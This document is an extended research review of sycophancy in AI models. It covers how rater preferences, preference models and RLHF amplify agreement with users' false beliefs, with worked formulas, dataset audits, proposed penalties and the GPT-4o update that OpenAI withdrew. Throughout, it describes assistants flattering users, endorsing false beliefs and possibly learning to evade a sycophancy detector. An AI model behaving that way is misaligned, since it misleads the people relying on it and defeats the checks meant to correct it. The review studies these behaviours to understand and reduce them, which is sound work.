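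In a harder test using the misconceptions, the researchers again drew 4,096 answers from the model they had told to deceive. They then counted how often the answer selected by the preference model still supported the false belief. On the hardest misconceptions, this happened about 75% of the time with Claude 2's preference model. It would have happened about 25% of the time with a judge that always chose a truthful answer when there was one. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, at least one answer refuted the false belief, but the preference model chose a false one. Claude 2 decided which answers counted as refutations, so its mistakes affect these figures.

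None of this establishes how much of the sycophancy came from raters. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that some of it came from the text the model first learned from and the example answers it was trained to imitate. Sharma and colleagues argue that a preference model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have trained it out. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the preference model rewarded sycophancy, since one that neither rewarded nor discouraged it would also have left it in place. The increases in sycophancy during reinforcement learning are stronger evidence of the raters' influence. Even a slight preference in the ratings can grow during training, as Shapira and colleagues later showed mathematically. But sycophancy could also have risen as a side effect of training the assistant to be warmer or more accommodating.

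Claude 2's preference model learned about helpfulness from people and about harmlessness from an AI system, so its scores didn't reflect human judgments alone. To isolate the raters' contribution, the researchers would have had to train two assistants from the same starting point, one on the original comparisons and one on a version rebalanced so that agreement with false beliefs never won. They tracked sycophancy only in assistants trained in the usual way, so they had no such baseline for measuring the increases.

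## Three rating datasets re-examined by whether the user was right

Raters may choose an answer that agrees with the user because the user was right, but Anthropic's 2023 analysis had no record of when this was so. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta re-examined Anthropic's data and two other sets of human choices, using an AI grader that judges the user's claims as well as the answers. They found a weak preference for agreement, much of it in cases where the user was right, and they argue that this undercuts the idea that human feedback broadly teaches assistants to flatter. This is the most serious challenge to that idea so far, although some figures in the paper's appendices support the idea more than its summary does.

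### Judging the claim, then the answer

The grader was Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, working from written rules and 27 worked examples. It gave each claim one of seven labels, including valid, invalid, contested and unsupported. "Unsupported" covered claims that lack good evidence but that nobody has disproved, such as the claim that turmeric cures arthritis. The grader also recorded how open the user seemed to disagreement and how much harm a mistaken reply could do.

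It then places the answer on a scale from 0 to 6. The steps are strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation. In the flu example, an answer explaining that antibiotics don't act on viruses is a strong challenge. An answer that just drafts the message to the doctor assumes the false belief without explicitly endorsing it, so it would probably count as omission or implicit validation.

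The two judgements together produce a yes-or-no flag for inappropriate agreement, which marks answers that fail to challenge a claim that needs correcting. A second flag, for inappropriate pushback, marks answers that strongly challenge a valid claim.

To check the first flag, three of the researchers labelled 299 answers and discussed their disagreements. The grader matched their majority verdict on 275 answers, or 92%. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged an answer that most of the researchers thought acceptable, so it flagged too many answers but didn't miss any. It did about as well on 99 further cases labelled by five experts.

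The main results depend on a harder judgement, which of two answers agrees with the user more. Two other AI models graded the same pairs from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, and any two of the three graders gave the same verdict (first answer, second answer or tie) on only 54% to 61% of them. If the grading errors are random, they hide part of any real difference between chosen and rejected answers, and the true preference for agreement is larger than the reported one. Errors shared by all three graders would be a bigger problem, because if all three mistake warmth for agreement, for instance, the results partly measure a preference for warmth.

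### Three ways of collecting a choice

Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user had made at least one claim. That left 41,783. The three datasets differ in almost every respect that might affect how people judge a correction:

| | HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | 115 paid raters playing the part of a user | Visitors to a public website | 3,603 paid raters in five countries |
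| Who writes the prompt | The rater | The visitor | The researchers or the rater at first, then the rater |
| What they compare | Two answers | Two answers, usually from different models | Four answers, most of them written to express different values |
| Examples graded | 18,060 | 12,759 | 10,964 |

HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless", is the dataset that Anthropic's researchers had analysed. Chatbot Arena's voters are closer to real users than Anthropic's paid raters were. But the two answers they compare usually come from different models, so a vote may reflect a general gap in ability and have little to do with whether an answer agrees with the user.

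Meta built Community Alignment to find out how people's values differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* explains that answers sampled from language models in the usual way tend to express much the same values, which leaves raters little to choose between. The researchers therefore told one model to write a set of answers representing diverse values. At the start of each conversation, raters saw three of these answers and one ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. They earned $28 to $90 an hour, and the project included training, attention tests and checks on the explanations they wrote.

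### A small margin in favour of agreement

The agreeability margin is the share of comparisons in which raters chose the more validating answer, minus the share in which they chose the less validating one. A margin of zero means they chose each equally often. For Community Alignment, the researchers compared the chosen answer with each of the three the rater did not choose, which gave 32,891 pairs.

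| Dataset | Chosen answer more validating | Tie | Chosen answer less validating | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, meaning that in many comparisons neither answer was more validating than the other. Excluding ties, raters chose the more validating answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These rates correspond to Bradley–Terry score gaps of about 0.36 and 0.1. The margins for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena therefore differ because of the number of ties, while Community Alignment's raters were closer to indifferent even with ties excluded.

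The other graders produced similar margins of +7.1% to +10.6% for HH-RLHF, +8.6% to +10.2% for Chatbot Arena, and +1.5% to +3.4% for Community Alignment. Individual verdicts are unreliable, but the overall margin is positive with every grader.

These are raw margins. Anthropic tried to hold other traits constant in its analysis, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not, so a validating answer may have won because it was also longer or friendlier, or because a better model wrote it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that Community Alignment's raters chose the single most agreeable of the four answers only 5.3% of the time. This may not reflect a distaste for agreement, because with so many ties, many sets of four may have contained no single most agreeable answer.

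### When the user was wrong

Bhattacharjee and colleagues split the comparisons by the validity and subject of the user's claims, which separates out the cases where the user needed correcting:

| The user's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
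| Contested, about facts | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |

The largest figure in the table is +23.4%, for invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena. In 100 such comparisons, voters chose the more validating answer about 23 more times than the less validating one. If about half the comparisons were ties, as in Chatbot Arena as a whole, the split would be roughly 36 to 12. Voters would then have picked the more validating answer about three times in four when one answer was more validating than the other.

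This is weaker evidence than it appears to be of a strong preference for being told one is in the right, because the invalid claim may not be the moral one. Users made more than two claims on average, and the grader classified each example by its least valid claim and under every subject it touched on. For example, someone might describe reading a partner's messages and add, wrongly, that the law allows it.

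Bhattacharjee and colleagues show results only for groups of more than 100 comparisons. If the Chatbot Arena group were barely that large, its 95% confidence interval would run from about +11% to +36%, so a real preference would still be likely. At that size, Community Alignment's −2.3% and HH-RLHF's +3.4% would be indistinguishable from zero and from each other.

HH-RLHF fits the researchers' account best, with its largest margins where users were right. Chatbot Arena fits it poorly, since the margin there was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid claims of either kind. A Community Alignment result in the appendix also doesn't fit it well. Among that dataset's American raters, the margin was +10.1% when the user was wrong about a fact and only +3.4% when the user was right about one. The first figure comes from 375 pairs but only 125 choices, because each choice among four answers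 supplies three pairs. Its 95% margin of error is between 7 and 12 points, depending on how similar the three pairs from each choice are.

When the user is wrong, the agreeing answer is usually the worse one, so raters who cared about accuracy would often reject it, and their margin should be well below zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead treat margins near zero as a sign that raters don't reward flattery. A margin of −2.3% on invalid claims could also mean that raters value truth and dislike correction almost equally, or that they didn't notice the error.

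The two yes-or-no flags make this clearer. In some pairs, one answer wrongly agreed with the user and the other did not. In others, one answer wrongly objected to a valid claim and the other did not. The published shares imply that raters chose the faulty answer this often:

| Dataset | When one answer wrongly agreed | When one answer wrongly objected |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
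| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

About three times in four, Chatbot Arena's voters rejected the answer that wrongly objected, but they slightly favoured the answer that wrongly agreed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues present the difference in agreement as small because the two answers had the same flag in more than 80% of pairs, which is fair for the dataset as a whole. But when the flags differed, raters in two of the three datasets favoured the answer that wrongly agreed, and raters in the third showed no preference either way.

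A dislike of bad news would produce this pattern, but so would the simpler fact that users notice a mistaken answer more easily when it contradicts their valid belief than when it agrees with their false one. The grader also flags an objection only when it is strong, but flags agreement even when the answer merely leaves out a relevant concern. It overcounts agreement too, so some of the "wrongly agreeing" answers that raters chose were probably fine.

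### Users who wanted to hear otherwise

If people mark down corrections because they dislike them, the effect should be weaker among those who ask for criticism. The grader classed users as low in openness if they were defensive or treated the matter as settled, and as high if they were reflective or invited criticism. Overall, the preference for validating answers was stronger when users were low in openness. For valid claims, the margin fell from +21.8% at low openness to +13.4% at high openness in Chatbot Arena, from +19.3% to +13.9% in HH-RLHF, and from +8.6% to +3.2% in Community Alignment.

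When users were wrong but seemed open to hearing it, Chatbot Arena voters leaned slightly towards the more challenging answer (a margin of −3.5%), while raters leaned towards the less challenging one in HH-RLHF (+6.7%) and Community Alignment (+4.1%). This may be because people in Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions and mean the openness they express, whereas a paid rater in HH-RLHF may type "be honest with me" without wanting honesty. The difference is small, however, and the researchers looked at many combinations of labels.

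The margin did not vary consistently with the stakes for the user. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, it rose from +7.8% to +16.3% in Chatbot Arena, fell from +12.5% to +2.9% in HH-RLHF, and hardly changed in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena result is worrying because it suggests that voters prefer agreement most where mistaken agreement could do the most harm. But high-stakes claims may also be more personal and draw more sympathetic answers of every kind.

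### Two halves of Anthropic's data

*ELEPHANT* also examines HH-RLHF, using different labels. GPT-4o judged whether each answer validated the user's feelings, was indirect, and accepted the user's framing, meaning the assumptions behind the request. As with the advice requests from other datasets, accepting the framing seemed to make no difference to which answer was preferred. In 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, 55% of both preferred and rejected answers accepted it.

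That equality conceals two large and opposite differences. HH-RLHF has a "helpful" part and a "harmless" part, and the researchers had drawn 5,000 prompts from each:

| Part of HH-RLHF | Preferred answers that accepted the user's framing | Rejected answers that did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 79% | 60% |
| Harmless | 31% | 49% |

*ELEPHANT* attributes the result for the harmless part to refusals, which are common among the preferred answers in that part and rarely go along with what the user assumes. In the helpful part, preferred answers accepted the user's framing 19 points more often than the others did, by far the largest difference there. They were also more direct, but did not differ significantly in validation. These raters apparently wanted an assistant to carry out the request as they had framed it.

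Nobody checked whether the framing was sound. Someone who asks how to descale a kettle is making a reasonable assumption, so an answer that questions it should lose. The 19 points therefore include sensible choices as well as any penalty for bad news, and only a validity check like Meta's could separate the two.

The split could also explain why HH-RLHF's margins in Meta's study were so low for invalid moral claims and high-stakes cases. Both categories probably include many requests that an assistant ought to refuse, and a refusal counts as a challenge to the user. If Meta's sample included the harmless part, raters' preference for refusals there may have offset a preference for agreement elsewhere. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe HH-RLHF's raters as choosing the more helpful answer and don't report the two parts separately.

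### Why the datasets disagree

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement depends on who does the rating, what examples they see and what kind of judgement the task requires. They suggest that Chatbot Arena voters may pick the answer they personally like, while Community Alignment raters, who see answers written to express different values, may weigh those values more deliberately.

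The mix of claims also varies between the datasets. HH-RLHF has more valid claims than Chatbot Arena, which has more invalid ones and many more defensive users. Claims about the user's own character or abilities appear in 37% of Community Alignment's examples and 10% to 13% of the others. This mix can't fully explain Community Alignment's low margin, because its margin is the lowest in every row of the table of claims above. Language doesn't explain it either. Two-thirds of Community Alignment's comparisons are in languages other than English, but the margin in the English part was +0.7%, even lower than in the whole dataset.

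The low margin in Community Alignment may be due more to the answers than to the raters. Most of the answers came from a model told to vary the values they expressed, and the grader found most pairs equally agreeable, so raters had few chances to reward flattery. When one answer was more agreeable, it may also have differed from its rivals in other ways the raters cared about. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show the same pairs of answers to people from all three groups. Until someone does, the low margin is promising for anyone choosing raters, but it doesn't show that these raters are less susceptible to flattery.

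### Agreement from other sources

If the ratings only weakly favour agreement, part of the sycophancy in finished assistants must come from something else. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. They found that most of the models' sycophancy was already present before preference training, which increased it in only four of nine comparisons.

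Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested two further sources. One is the AI judge that some developers use in place of human raters. The researchers picked 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to mislead a judge, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. None of the rubrics mentioned sycophancy, but the one for social harmony favoured answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. They then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores under each rubric, and again under a rubric favouring the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to pursue the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests and those trained against them in 36.9%, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. Training with a neutral judge produced 37.9%. Because the researchers chose these values expecting trouble, the gap shows that the problem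 can arise but doesn't measure how often it does. Among another 20 values picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

The other source operates after training, when an assistant receives information about the user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the cause was not just the extra text. However, the researchers invented the users and wrote the questions to suit their profiles, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use.

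The margins can't be compared with the 2.95 and 6.97 points to rank the causes of sycophancy, because the margins describe people's choices and the points describe changes in how often an assistant gives in. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the three datasets, so they can't say how much sycophancy a 10% margin would produce.

Even ratings that reward agreement only when the user is right could do harm. Suppose again that 800 of 1,000 users are right and that raters always choose the accurate answer. Agreement then wins four times in five, so a preference model that can't tell which 200 users are wrong fits the ratings best by scoring agreement about 1.4 higher than disagreement for every user, including those 200. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility and recommend that developers check the balance of valid and invalid claims before training. The danger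 is greatest for false beliefs that the preference model doesn't recognise as false, which raters are also most likely to miss.

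## How a slight preference for agreement becomes a trained habit

Raters favour agreement only slightly in most of the data, but RLHF trains the assistant towards whichever answer scores higher, so it can turn this slight preference into a strong tendency to agree. Shapira and colleagues derived mathematically when RLHF increases agreement with false beliefs, and by how much. Their theorems describe idealised training, with unlimited ratings and an optimiser that finds the exact best solution.

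### From raters' choices to a score gap

For a single prompt in which the user states a false belief, the starting model might give answers that agree with the belief or answers that correct it. A rater's choice affects how agreeing answers as a group rank against corrections only when the rater compares a mixed pair, with one answer of each kind. A choice between two agreeing answers affects only how those two rank against each other.

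Shapira and colleagues therefore summarise the raters' leaning with a number they call the mixed-pair bias. For each mixed pair, they convert the probability P that a rater chooses the agreeing answer to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). They then average the log-odds over all mixed pairs, giving more weight to answers that the starting model produces more often. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters correctly, the mixed-pair bias equals the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the corrections.

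A positive bias is a preference for answers that agree with the user, whichever side of a debate the user takes. Raters might prefer an answer that supports rent control when a supporter asks, and one that opposes it when an opponent asks. The bias would be positive on both prompts, so balancing the political views in a dataset would not remove it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled rating makes the bias worse.

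### What training does with the gap

In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the developer optimises. It is the inverse of the weight on the penalty for departing from the starting model, so a β of 5 means a penalty weight of 0.2.

Agreement rises exactly when it has a positive covariance with the multiplier e^(βr), in other words when agreeing answers tend to receive larger multipliers than corrections. With only two kinds of answer, the new rate is:

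agreement after training = p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

Here p is the starting rate of agreement, m₁ is the average multiplier among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among corrections. Agreement rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller.

Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of mixed pairs, about as often as Chatbot Arena's voters chose an answer that wrongly agreed over one that didn't. The score gap is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing answers have the same score and so do all corrections. If β is 5, training makes each agreeing answer e^(5 × 0.20), or about 2.7, times as likely relative to each correction. If a model agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before training, its odds of agreeing rise from 30:70 to about 82:70, so it then agrees 54% of the time, a 24-point rise from a rater preference five points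 above even.

The result depends heavily on where the model starts:

| Agreement before training | After training, β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 36% |
| 30% | 34% | 54% | 96% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | Nearly 100% |

At β = 5, a model that almost never agrees with the false belief gains less than two points, because this kind of training only reweights answers the model already gives, and few of those agree. An assistant that reliably tells people antibiotics don't work on flu should therefore keep doing so, even if raters slightly prefer agreement. This protection weakens under heavier optimisation, as the last column shows.

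### When scores vary within each group

Because real scores differ from answer to answer, the strength of the optimisation can change the direction of the effect as well as its size. For small β, the change in agreement is approximately β × p(1 − p) × the gap between the average scores of agreeing and other answers. Light training therefore raises agreement if agreeing answers score higher on average.

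Heavier training depends more on the highest-scoring answers, because the multiplier grows exponentially with the score. Suppose every agreeing answer about flu scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which explain viruses exceptionally well, score 5. Light training favours agreement, because the average correction scores only 0.25. With β at 0.2, the rate of agreement rises from 30% to about 33%. With β at 2, it falls below 1%, because the few excellent corrections come to make up nearly all the answers. A few exceptionally persuasive falsehoods could instead make heavy training increase agreement.

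A majority preference for agreement also need not give agreeing answers a higher average score, because log-odds give lopsided results far more weight than close ones. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it loses 99% of the time, agreement wins about 54% of mixed pairs. But the average log-odds are about −0.09, so very light training would reduce agreement. This exception is narrow. Once β passes about 0.1 in this example, training discards the fawning answers, keeps the ordinary agreeing ones, and raises agreement. At β = 5, the agreement rate rises from 30% to about 75%.

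The Bradley–Terry formula gives each answer one fixed score, so it can't describe raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the mixed-pair bias is positive but the fitted model gives corrections the higher average score. They prove that this can't happen if the bias is larger than ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the fitted model's average error in predicting mixed pairs and every true and predicted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the bias has to exceed 0.22 for the guarantee to hold. A 55% preference, with a bias of 0.20, is slightly too small.

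Best-of-N sampling works the same way, except that only the ranking of the scores matters. In the simplified example, every agreeing answer outscores every correction by 0.20, so the user sees an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N drafts agrees. With four drafts, this happens 76% of the time. A gap of 0.01 would produce the same result. A small gap matters much less when scores vary a lot among the agreeing answers and among the corrections.

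### Testing the tilt in real preference models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often preference models favour agreement by adding a sign of the user's view to factual questions. In some prompts, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat if you stop exercising. In others, the user questioned an answer the assistant had already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate and correct any mistake. Three small open preference models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

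Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, while correcting answers scored higher on most prompts. The share favouring agreement was similar for all three preference models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user questioned an earlier answer. For these models, the theory therefore predicts that training will increase agreement on some questions and reduce it on others.

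The measured preference for agreement may partly reflect style. For the agreeing answers, the researchers instructed the model never to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made those answers sound more confident, and they did not control for length or warmth. A few prompts also contained no real error, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

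The researchers next checked whether the tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by the direction of the tilt, drew ordinary answers from a different language model, and used the preference model to pick the best of N. As N grew, agreement with the user rose on the prompts tilted towards agreement and fell on the others. Part of this result is almost guaranteed, because the same preference model measured the tilt and picked the answers. It is still informative, because a tilt measured on one model's deliberately one-sided answers carried over to another model's ordinary ones.

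They also compared a published Llama model before and after reinforcement learning, and found more sycophancy afterwards. That fits the theory but is weaker support, since they didn't run the training themselves or vary the scores behind it. No one asked human raters to judge the mixed pairs on these prompts, and a small preference model might favour a wrong answer just because it can't identify the right one. The tests therefore support the second half of the account, from scores to behaviour, much better than the first, from raters to scores.

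### Audits of newer preference models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) dealt with that last problem by testing each preference model only on questions it could answer. They kept the questions on which the model scored the correct option highest, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt and scored the options again. Four of the five models were recent and near the top of a public ranking; the fifth, DeBERTa, was older.

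| Preference model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |

A perfect model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The second column helps distinguish deference from confusion. DeBERTa agreed with the user about equally often whether the user was right or wrong, and adding the correct answer to the prompt made it switch away from that answer 40% of the time. Much of its apparent sycophancy may be instability. AllenAI's model almost always agreed with a correct suggestion and usually agreed with a wrong one, which looks much more like deference.

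Model size and training both seem to affect how often a model gives in to wrong suggestions. The two Skywork-Qwen models went through the same training process, and the larger one gave in about half as often. AllenAI's model and Skywork-Llama-8B are both built on Llama 3.1 8B, but their rates were 58% and 31%. Developers can evidently reduce the problem through their choice of data and methods, though none of the five models came close to eliminating it.

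Fein and colleagues also tested admissions of uncertainty, another kind of bad news. When they put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer, the preference models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. Training an assistant on these scores would reward it for not expressing uncertainty, even if no user had stated a belief to agree with.

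The results for flattery are less worrying, as the preference models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured gushing rewrites no more than people did. A preference model can therefore favour deference to a user's factual claims without strongly favouring compliments, and auditing for one reveals little about the other.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for one possible remedy, replacing human raters with AI judges. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) found in *From Constitutions to Control* that this doesn't always work. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, into a list of 329 behaviours that a language model could score. Three open models then used the constitution to rank candidate answers. The researchers fitted a weight to each of 89 behaviours that varied enough to be informative, so that the weighted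 sum of the scores predicted the rankings.

The weight on sycophancy should have been negative. It was for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but it was close to zero for Alibaba's Qwen3 and positive for Google's Gemma 3. Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy despite instructions to avoid it, and no human rater was involved at that stage. Gemma may have learned the habit from people earlier, or the sycophantic answers may have had other qualities missing from the list.

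### How much of the habit comes from this stage

Preference training can only amplify agreement that a model already shows, and models show a good deal of it before this stage. Yang and colleagues found that preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four, far less than the 24 points in the worked example. One of their models agreed with users' opinions 92% of the time both before and after preference training, and the formula allows little further increase from such a high starting point.

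Their evidence doesn't rule out human raters as a source of the preference for agreement. In all three model families, internal activity associated with sycophancy was stronger on average for the chosen answers in the preference data than for the rejected ones. Much of the earlier training data also came from larger models that had been through preference training, so the open models could have learned to prefer agreement from those answers. All three models were small, and their developers trained them directly on the comparisons, without a separate preference model.

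An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. If scores favour agreement on a third of questions and correction on the rest, training could make the assistant much more compliant on that third while barely changing the overall rate. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a pattern like this in 741 saved versions of models from 30 open lineages. They gave each model a short moral account, wrote its first verdict for it, and had the user push back. Models in most lineages already gave way before post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Later training moved the average up or down.

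But the pattern of which questions a model gave way on formed mostly during post-training, and models built from the same base ended up vulnerable on different questions. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, using the version saved after preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which questions the finished model would give way on. Using a model trained from the same base by another route removed only 19%. The questions asked for moral verdicts, and the researchers counted any change of verdict, whether or not the first was right, so the finding doesn't establish that preference training made errors more common. But it does mean that a flat average is poor evidence that preference training had no effect.

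*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two behaviours. Every base model tested already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. The base models largely did not drop an answer just because the user objected, but every post-trained version did. Huang and Cai found both behaviours earlier in training, perhaps because their models were defending verdicts that the researchers had written. Post-training also includes imitating example answers, so neither study attributes the change to raters alone.

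### Penalising agreement after the ratings are in

If raters' preferences are hard to change, a developer can adjust the scores instead. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if training would not increase agreement

In the worked example, λ is 0.20, which exactly cancels the score gap and leaves agreement at 30%. The researchers prove that this penalty produces the assistant closest to the result of ordinary training among all those that agree no more often than the starting model. The assistant keeps the effects of the raters' other preferences, such as a liking for clear corrections over muddled ones. The researchers also describe a version with one penalty for all false beliefs, because calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation.

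They did not test the penalty in training. It is also meant only to stop agreement from rising. Reducing the 30% already there would require a larger penalty, which would no longer be the smallest possible change.

Penalising an assistant for agreeing with users' false beliefs is difficult in practice because agreement is hard to detect. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an assistant can endorse one through what it emphasises. Any detector makes mistakes, and an assistant trained against it may learn to exploit them, for instance by agreeing in ways the detector misses. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false. A developer who could reliably tell would need the penalty less, because they could reward accuracy directly.

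Penalising all agreement avoids that requirement but punishes the assistant for agreeing with users who are right. Fein and colleagues had this problem when they tried to remove agreement from the preference models' internal activity. They averaged the activity separately for agreeing and disagreeing answers, took the difference as a direction, and deleted that direction before the model calculated its score. The same method worked well for the bias against hedged answers, but with agreement they couldn't reduce support for wrong suggestions without also reducing support for correct ones or causing some other problem.

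Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had more success on questions of taste. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a preference model's internal activity, and subtracted its output from the model's score. They then asked an assistant for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and used the score to pick the best of up to 32 answers. As the number of answers grew, feedback picked with the ordinary score followed the user's opinion more closely, much as Anthropic had found with Claude 2, while feedback picked with the adjusted score followed it less closely. They only selected among answers and did not train the assistant on the adjusted score, so it had no chance to learn to give sycophantic answers that the probe would miss.

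Gaebler and colleagues avoided judging whether the user is right. Their grader compares an answer with fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scores how much the substance has changed. An assistant that would have praised the poem anyway is not penalised for agreeing with a user who likes it. The researchers increased the penalty on this score, picked the best candidate answers under the new weighting, and trained the three models to imitate those answers.

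They measured the result by having each model rate the same text out of five twice, once for a user who liked it and once for a user who didn't. Stronger penalties substantially narrowed the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement extended to written arguments. Some difference remained, partly because of grading errors. The candidate answers were fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the penalty would work in reinforcement learning, where an assistant can keep generating new answers until it finds ones that fool the grader.

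Retraining the preference model is another option, but it can overshoot. Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to contain more flattery. Disagreement over flattery between the preference models and the human majority rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already rewarded flattery less than people did. The same method cut disagreement over vague answers by 22.8 percentage points. A correction like this helps only if the developer has first measured whether the preference model rewards the trait more or less than people do.

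Even if raters' scores were perfectly corrected, there might still be a reason to flatter users. In the mathematical model of *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), a company wants its assistant to look reliable, and users check surprising answers more often. Shading the truth towards what users already believe therefore reduces checking and hides the assistant's errors. If the company advertises high enough precision, the assistant becomes sycophantic even though nothing rewards agreement. The argument is purely theoretical.

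## Thumbs, hearts and return visits as training signals at OpenAI and Meta

In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It withdrew the resulting update within days because the model flattered people. OpenAI's explanation only tentatively supports the conclusion that users reward flattery and that training on their ratings produces it. Two papers from Meta describe in more detail what happens when a company trains a model on the buttons its users press.

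### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024. Each combined many training adjustments, which staff often tested separately first. The April update changed how the model used feedback, more recent data and memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT use stored information about a user. One of these changes added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal.

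The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests. The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while the others kept the old one, and those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who chatted with the model said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company chose to follow the users' reactions over the testers' doubts.

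The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Many users had complained about the flattery or mocked it. The software developer Simon Willison heard from several journalists who were planning to write about it. His favourite example was a Reddit post about the new model's response to a literal "shit on a stick".

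The complaints are hard to reconcile with the good test results unless the two came from different people or measured different things. Neither people who post on Reddit nor people who press thumbs are a random sample of users. The same person might also enjoy praise in a single answer but be tired of it by the end of the week. OpenAI's explanation was closer to the second possibility. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and neglecting how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

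### How much the thumbs contributed

OpenAI knows that it added the thumbs reward, saw good test results, heard the testers' doubts and launched the update anyway, but it is less sure why the model became sycophantic. In the longer account it published on 2 May, it called its explanation an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably made the shift larger.

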